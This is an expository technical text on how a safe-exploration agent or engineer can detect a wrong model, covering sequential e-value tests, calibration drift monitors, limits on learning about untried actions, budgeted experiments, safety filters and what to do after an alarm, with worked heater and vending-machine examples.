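A user can refute some assumptions with simple arithmetic. For example, exact readings of f give a lower bound on its norm, and if the assumed B is below that bound, it is too small. If f lies outside the kernel's RKHS, the bound grows without limit as the agent adds data, and Wenzel and colleagues write that such growth is easy to detect. But they assume that the agent can take exact readings safely, and a bound that is still rising after twenty readings may level off later.

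The intervals that SafeOpt already computes allow a similar check. If they are all valid, every interval computed for an action contains that action's true value, so those intervals must overlap. When the assumptions hold, the chance that they ever fail to overlap is at most δ. An agent that finds two intervals for the same action that don't overlap therefore has good reason to stop trusting its safe set.

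Often no single reading contradicts the model outright, so the engineer has to judge whether the readings as a whole are plausible. In a posterior predictive check, she draws models from her posterior, simulates a data set from each, and compares a summary of each data set with the same summary of the real data. Suppose she assumes the noise has a standard deviation of 1, but it is really 3. About 5% of the simulated readings are more than 1.96 away from the prediction, compared with 51% of the real ones.

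The choice of summary matters because the overall scatter can look right even when the weather shifts all of an afternoon's readings by the same amount. The engineer would notice the problem only if she checked whether readings from the same afternoon resemble each other.

Repeating such checks also causes false alarms. Farran (2026) points out in *When Your Model Stops Working* that someone who tests a correct model every day at the 5% level will almost certainly get a false alarm within a year.

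### A sequential test, reading by reading

A sequential test allows the engineer to check after every reading without adding to the risk of a false alarm. She needs two predictions for each reading: p₀, which comes from her model, and p₁, which comes from an alternative she wants to test it against. The simplest version, which *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections* (2026) describes, works like this:

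1. Before the reading, she fixes p₀ and p₁.
2. After the reading y, she computes the e-value, e = p₁(y)/p₀(y). It is above 1 if the alternative predicted the reading better.
3. She multiplies all the e-values so far to get a running product M, which starts at 1.
4. She raises the alarm when M exceeds 1/α, where α is the false-alarm rate she accepts. For α = 0.01, the alarm level is 100.

If the model is right, the average e-value is exactly 1, because averaging p₁/p₀ over readings drawn from p₀ gives the total probability under p₁. M then behaves like the money of a gambler who stakes all of it on a fair bet each round. *Betting on Bets* (2026) notes that statisticians often describe M as the wealth of a sceptic betting against the model.

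Ville's inequality, which the proof for Bengio and colleagues' guardrail also used, limits the chance of M ever exceeding 1/α to at most α. *Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests* (2025) illustrates this with a series of fair bets, in which the chance of ever doubling one's money is at most 50%. If a gambler could turn 1 into 100 more than 1% of the time and then stop, he would end up with more than 1 on average, which is impossible with fair bets.

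In the example with the wrong noise level, suppose the engineer measures a quantity whose true value she knows. Her model gives the noise a standard deviation of 1, and her alternative gives it 3. For a reading that is off by r, the logarithm of the e-value is

ln e = (4/9)·r² − ln 3.

Here are three readings:

| Error of the reading | e-value | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
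| 3.0 | 18.2 | 6.8 |
| −3.0 | 18.2 | 123 |

The small error favours her model and the two large ones favour the alternative. The product passes 100 at the third reading, so she raises the alarm.

If the true standard deviation is 3, r² averages 9, and the natural logarithm of the product rises on average by 4 − ln 3, or about 2.9, per reading. The alarm level of 100 corresponds to a logarithm of about 4.6, which the average passes after two readings. The alarm comes with the first reading in 23% of runs, by the second in 44% and by the tenth in more than 95%.

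The alternative does not have to be exactly right. If the engineer assumed a standard deviation of 2 instead of 3, the product would still gain 2.7 nats per reading. But if the true standard deviation were 1.2, the test against 3 would lose about 0.5 nats per reading and would probably never raise an alarm. The engineer can run tests against ten alternatives and average their products, which keeps the false-alarm guarantee. The logarithm of the average is at most ln 10, or 2.3 nats, below that of the best of the ten products.

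If the model has unknown parameters, the prediction averaged over the posterior can serve as p₀. The false-alarm rate then holds on average over the prior, but the rate for an individual model in the class may be higher.

According to *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026), the false-alarm bound holds whenever and for whatever reason the user stops monitoring. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) explains that, because the bound is this general, the real false-alarm rate can be well below α, which makes the test slower than it needs to be. A user who commits in advance to a maximum number of readings can use a lower alarm level.

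The same test doesn't help with the heater whose overshoot is flat up to setting 5 and then rises. Suppose the engineer's model is the flat line at 0.8 °C and her alternative happens to be the true curve. The two give identical predictions at settings 3, 4 and 5, so every e-value from those settings is exactly 1, and the product stays at 1 however many readings she takes there.

### Detecting a later change

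A model can also be right at first and become wrong when the system changes. Farran's PITMonitor looks for changes in a model's calibration. For each reading, it computes the share of the predicted distribution that lies below the actual value. If a model gives a 70% chance that the overshoot will be under 1 °C and the actual overshoot is 1 °C, this share is 0.7. For a calibrated model, the shares are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

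The monitor then ranks each new share among all the earlier ones. As long as nothing changes, every rank is equally likely. The monitor divides the possible ranks into 100 bins and tracks how often each bin comes up. If a new rank falls in a bin that should have received 1% of the earlier ranks but received 2%, its e-value is 2. Because nobody knows when a change might begin, the monitor combines tests that start at every possible time, giving later starts less weight. Its chance of ever raising a false alarm is still at most α.

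Farran tested the monitor on 10,000 artificial data streams, each with 2,500 readings before a change and 2,500 after it. With α = 0.05, it raised a false alarm in 3.8% of the streams and detected the change in all the others. The average delay was 77 readings for a sudden change across the whole input range, 189 for a gradual one, and 1,919 for a change that began in one part of the range and spread. Another detector, ADWIN, had delays of 27, 27 and 115 readings for the same three types of change. It also had fewer false alarms in this test, but it has no guarantee for monitoring without a time limit. Four other detectors, at their default settings, raised false alarms in about 90% or more of the streams.

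For an agent like the radiator controller, which tries one pair of gains per day, a delay of 77 readings lasts eleven weeks and a delay of 1,919 readings lasts more than five years.

The monitor compares new readings with earlier ones, so it does not detect a model that has been wrong in the same way from the start. If the model assumes a noise level of 1 but the noise has always been 3, the monitor will not react. A user who wants to detect both changes and constant errors needs a likelihood-ratio test as well. Farran also warns that the monitor may miss a change after a very long stable period, because new readings soon become part of the record it compares against.

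### Faults at actions nobody has tried

All these tests use the record of what the agent did and what happened. In *Exploration & Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator*, Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues (2026) prove limits on what can be learned from such a record. They consider an operator who runs many similar units, such as shops, and has calculated the best policy in a simulator fitted to historical data. Later, an unobserved variable, such as customer demand, may drift. If a shop keeps ordering the same amount and sells out, the operator can't tell whether a larger order would have sold too.

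Suppose two environments behave identically for every combination of state and action that the agent ever reaches, and differ only in the others. The agent starts the same way in both, so its first result has the same distribution in both. Its next action depends only on the record so far, so that action and its result also have the same distribution in both. By induction, so does the whole record. An alarm is computed from the record, so it is equally likely in both environments. A test with a 1% false-alarm rate therefore has at most a 1% chance of detecting the difference, no matter how the test is designed or how long the record is.

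The operator can learn about an untried action without trying it if she knows how it relates to the tried ones. Suppose demand is either low or high on any day. She knows that a shop that orders 2 units sells 1 on a low day and 2 on a high day, and that a shop that orders 4 would sell 1 or 3.5. If average sales with the small order are 1.6, then 60% of days have high demand, and the large order would sell 2.5 on average. With a third, medium level of demand, the average of 1.6 would fit many mixtures of low, medium and high days. Parikh and colleagues give the exact condition under which the tried actions determine the mixture. The operator must still know how much each order would sell at each level of demand, which is itself an assumption about the model class.

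### What it costs to find out

Without such knowledge, somebody has to try the action. Parikh and colleagues show that this cannot be free. Suppose that in an unchanged system, each try of the action costs at least p compared with the current policy. Then a strategy that detects the change with probability q and raises a false alarm with probability α has an expected loss of at least

p · (q − α)

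when nothing has changed. If p is 100 dollars, a 90% chance of detection with a 1% false-alarm rate costs at least 89 dollars. A limit on spending also limits detection. An operator who holds twelve reviews and allows an expected loss of 2 dollars at each can detect the change with a probability of at most 25%.

They propose running tests within a budget for losses. At each review, the operator uses the current model to calculate the loss from each possible test, and admits tests until the total reaches the budget. Each test assigns actions at random to some of the units for a period she has fixed in advance, while all other units keep the current policy.

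They compared this with other strategies in a simulation of 999 vending machines over 1,024 days. Each day a machine receives one of six possible orders, and demand may shift. The results below are gains or losses relative to keeping the old policy, for the case where unsold goods are expensive and a shift reaches many machines. In the column with a shift, demand rises in eight of the nine zones, and ordinary sales provide no data on the larger orders that have become more profitable. That column gives the median over five speeds of change, and the last column gives the result for one of those speeds.

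| Strategy | Shift in demand | No shift |
|---|---|---|
| Recalibrating from ordinary sales | +51% | +0.7% |
| Experiments with a budget | +72% | −1.1% |
| Thompson sampling | +50% | −94.7% |
| Optimistic exploration | +35% | −26.4% |

The experiments gained the most after a shift and lost little without one. Thompson sampling and optimistic exploration (which favours actions that might turn out well) can try unprofitable orders on any machine for as long as the system runs. In a separate test, mistakes were expensive and the shift affected only a few of the 27 machines. Optimistic exploration went bankrupt in 86% of runs and Thompson sampling in 41%, compared with about 12% for the experiments and 7% for recalibration.

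Experiments were not always worthwhile. When unsold goods were cheap, no strategy gained more than about 4%. When goods were expensive but the shift affected few machines, recalibration usually did best. If demand reversed every 256 days, the experiments' lead over recalibration shrank to 2%. Choosing tests at random worked about as well as using the simulator's ranking, so an operator who suspects that her simulator is wrong can rely on it less when choosing tests. But all these results come from a single simulated business.

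The budget has a serious weakness for safe exploration, because the operator uses the model she is testing to calculate the loss from each test. A heater model that leaves out the sticking valve would predict no loss from trying setting 6. Parikh and colleagues' bound on the real loss includes a term for the model's errors at the tested actions, but nobody knows the size of these errors beforehand. Their theorem on the loss required for detection also counts only the loss in an unchanged system, and the loss from trying the action may be much larger when the fault is real.

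### When the first informative reading is the accident

The engineer with the sticking valve assumed a thermometer error of at most 0.1 °C and a slope of at most 0.5 °C per setting, so readings at neighbouring settings should differ by at most 0.7 °C. The agent measured 1.2 °C at setting 5 and 2.4 °C at setting 6. This difference of 1.2 °C means that at least one assumption is wrong, but by the time the agent had this evidence, setting 6 had already caused the violation that the method was meant to prevent.

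The central difficulty in detecting a wrong model during exploration is that the first evidence of the error may come from the accident itself. A sequential test needs roughly ln(1/α) divided by the average gain per reading to detect an error. For the wrong noise level, that is about two readings, and both can be harmless. For the sticking valve, every reading up to setting 5 has zero gain, and the first reading with any gain comes from the accident. If the harm is irreversible, even a perfect test would raise its alarm too late. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* makes the same point about agents without prior knowledge, which will violate constraints because they can learn about unsafe transitions only through trial and error.

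The difficulty is less severe for dangers that harmless readings can reveal in advance, and in systems where the first failure is small enough to accept.

### Warning signs and small steps

An agent that turns the heater up one setting at a time can find out that its flat-line model is wrong before the overshoot exceeds the 2.0 °C limit. The true overshoot is flat up to setting 5 and then rises by one degree per setting. At setting 6 it is 1.8 °C, while the model predicted 0.8 °C. With a noise level of 0.1 °C, the reading is off by about ten standard deviations, which is enough for an alarm. If the agent had moved straight from setting 5 to setting 7, its first informative reading would have been 2.8 °C, which is over the limit.

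Small steps help when the danger grows gradually and each step is smaller than the remaining margin. This is close to assuming a slope limit, and it fails in the same way if the danger jumps suddenly. The agent also has to measure the quantity that changes. For the part that wore out on its 200th trial, earlier successes gave no warning, but measurements of its vibration or thickness might have.

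Some systems show warning signs even when the final outcome changes abruptly. Tokmak and colleagues' example was a system that multiplies its state by a number a at every step and becomes unstable when a exceeds 1. The time it needs to recover from a small push grows gradually as a approaches 1. The effect of the push halves in about 7 steps at a = 0.9, 69 at a = 0.99 and 693 at a = 0.999. An engineer who gives the system a small push at each new controller setting can see that recovery is slowing and stop changing the setting before a reaches 1. She has to assume that a changes smoothly with the setting and that the push is harmless.

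Warning signs also have to come early enough. Suppose a valve is clogging, and the overshoot starts 0.8 °C below the limit and rises by 0.02 °C per day, so it reaches the limit after 40 days. A monitor that needs 77 readings to raise the alarm will be more than a month late if it gets one reading per day. With five readings per day, it raises the alarm after about 15 days, when the overshoot has risen by only 0.3 °C.

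Reversible steps add protection if the agent can undo them before they do damage. An engineer can restore a heater's old gains the next morning, but a car heading for a wall at high speed cannot stop in time. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* deliberately excludes agents that can stop just before an unsafe state. A wrong model can also mispredict whether a step is reversible, so the engineer should check by going back from each new setting to the old one before moving further.

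### Small samples, fixed limits and human review

A firm with 1,000 similar heaters can try new gains in ten homes first. If the model is wrong in every home, at most ten families suffer, and the other 990 benefit from the discovery. But a small trial can easily miss rare faults. If one home in a hundred has a sticking valve, a trial in ten homes has a 10% chance of including one, and the firm would need about 300 homes for a 95% chance.

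The firm also has to assume that the ten homes are typical, that harm in one home does not spread to others and that any harm appears before the trial ends. But a fire or an infection can spread between homes, and a drug's slow-acting side effects can appear after the trial. Even if the trial works as planned, it limits the number of victims but doesn't protect the first one.

Limits that do not depend on the learned model can prevent harm even before anyone discovers that the model is wrong. For example, a thermal cut-out works the same way whether the agent's model is right or wrong. It still needs a working sensor, and the designer must have chosen the right quantity to limit. A temperature cut-out does not protect against carbon monoxide.

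Safety filters for learned controllers replace any action that would leave the region considered safe. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* observes that most use constraints designed by people, which tend to be so strict that the agent can hardly do anything useful. Filters that learn the safe region from old data are more flexible, but they depend on how well the data cover that region. Frauenknecht and colleagues report a roughly hundredfold reduction in failures with a learned filter, but even this filter can miss errors that all its ensemble members share.

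Filters and monitors can also work against each other. The more reliably a filter keeps the agent in familiar territory, the fewer readings the monitor gets from elsewhere, and by Parikh and colleagues' theorem it can then detect nothing about those places. If the monitor raises no alarm while a strict filter is in place, that is evidence only that the model works where the filter allows the agent to go, so it doesn't justify relaxing the filter to let the agent go elsewhere.

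Human reviewers can help with this problem because they may know things that are not in the record. A technician may know that this type of valve sticks, which even a million readings at settings 3 to 5 could not reveal. But review only helps if somebody has the relevant knowledge and thinks of it in time. In the Castle Bravo test, specialists knew that the fuel contained lithium-7 and still left its contribution out. Reviewers also need time for each case. If a firm checks 1,000 heaters every day at the 5% level, its reviewers face about 50 false alarms per day and will soon stop taking them seriously. With a sequential test at the 1% level, they can expect at most ten false alarms over the heaters' lifetime.

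### After an alarm

An alarm means that at least one assumption is probably wrong, but it does not identify which. The agent should therefore immediately stop trying new actions and stop relying on the safe set it has already computed. SafeOpt never removes an action from that set, so implementers have to add this step. The agent can no longer justify actions that it certified only through the model, but it still has direct evidence about actions it has tried many times, provided that the system has not changed since.

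The usual fallback is to return to the seed actions. This is reasonable if the model was wrong from the start, because the seed actions never depended on it. If the alarm came from a monitor for later changes, the seed actions may also have become unsafe, so switching off is better where possible. A heater can be off for an hour without much harm, but a car in traffic or a ventilator cannot safely stop. Engineers need a tested fallback policy for such systems before exploration begins.

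The engineer can also respond in stages, for example by pausing exploration when the running product reaches 10 and withdrawing the safe set when it reaches 100. If her model is right, she has at most a 10% chance of ever pausing and at most a 1% chance of ever withdrawing the safe set. A low first threshold makes sense when a needless pause does little harm. In the example with the wrong noise level, the average run passes 10 after a single reading.

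The readings then help diagnose the problem. In Farran's method, the shares pile up near 0 and 1 if the model was overconfident, and near the middle if it was too cautious. If they lean to one side, the model's predictions were systematically too high or too low. The method also estimates when the change began. This estimate was off by 1.2 readings on average for changes that happened suddenly everywhere, but by more than 1,800 for changes that spread from one region. Farran notes that an alarm can also mean the model's calibration has improved, so a person should look at the pattern before anyone replaces the model.

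Before the system refits itself and carries on, the engineer should look for patterns in the errors by time of day, weather and setting. If the noise was simply larger than assumed, tripling its standard deviation in the model may be enough. But a larger noise term will also absorb the effect of a missing input, such as sunshine or outdoor temperature, and the alarm will stop without anyone having found the cause.

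The repaired model needs a new test that starts at 1 and uses only new readings, because she chose the repair to fit the old ones. Each new test adds its own false-alarm rate, so three tests at 1% each have a combined rate of up to 3%. Exploration should also restart from actions whose safety she can justify without the old model, because the new guarantee depends on new assumptions that the alarm does not confirm.
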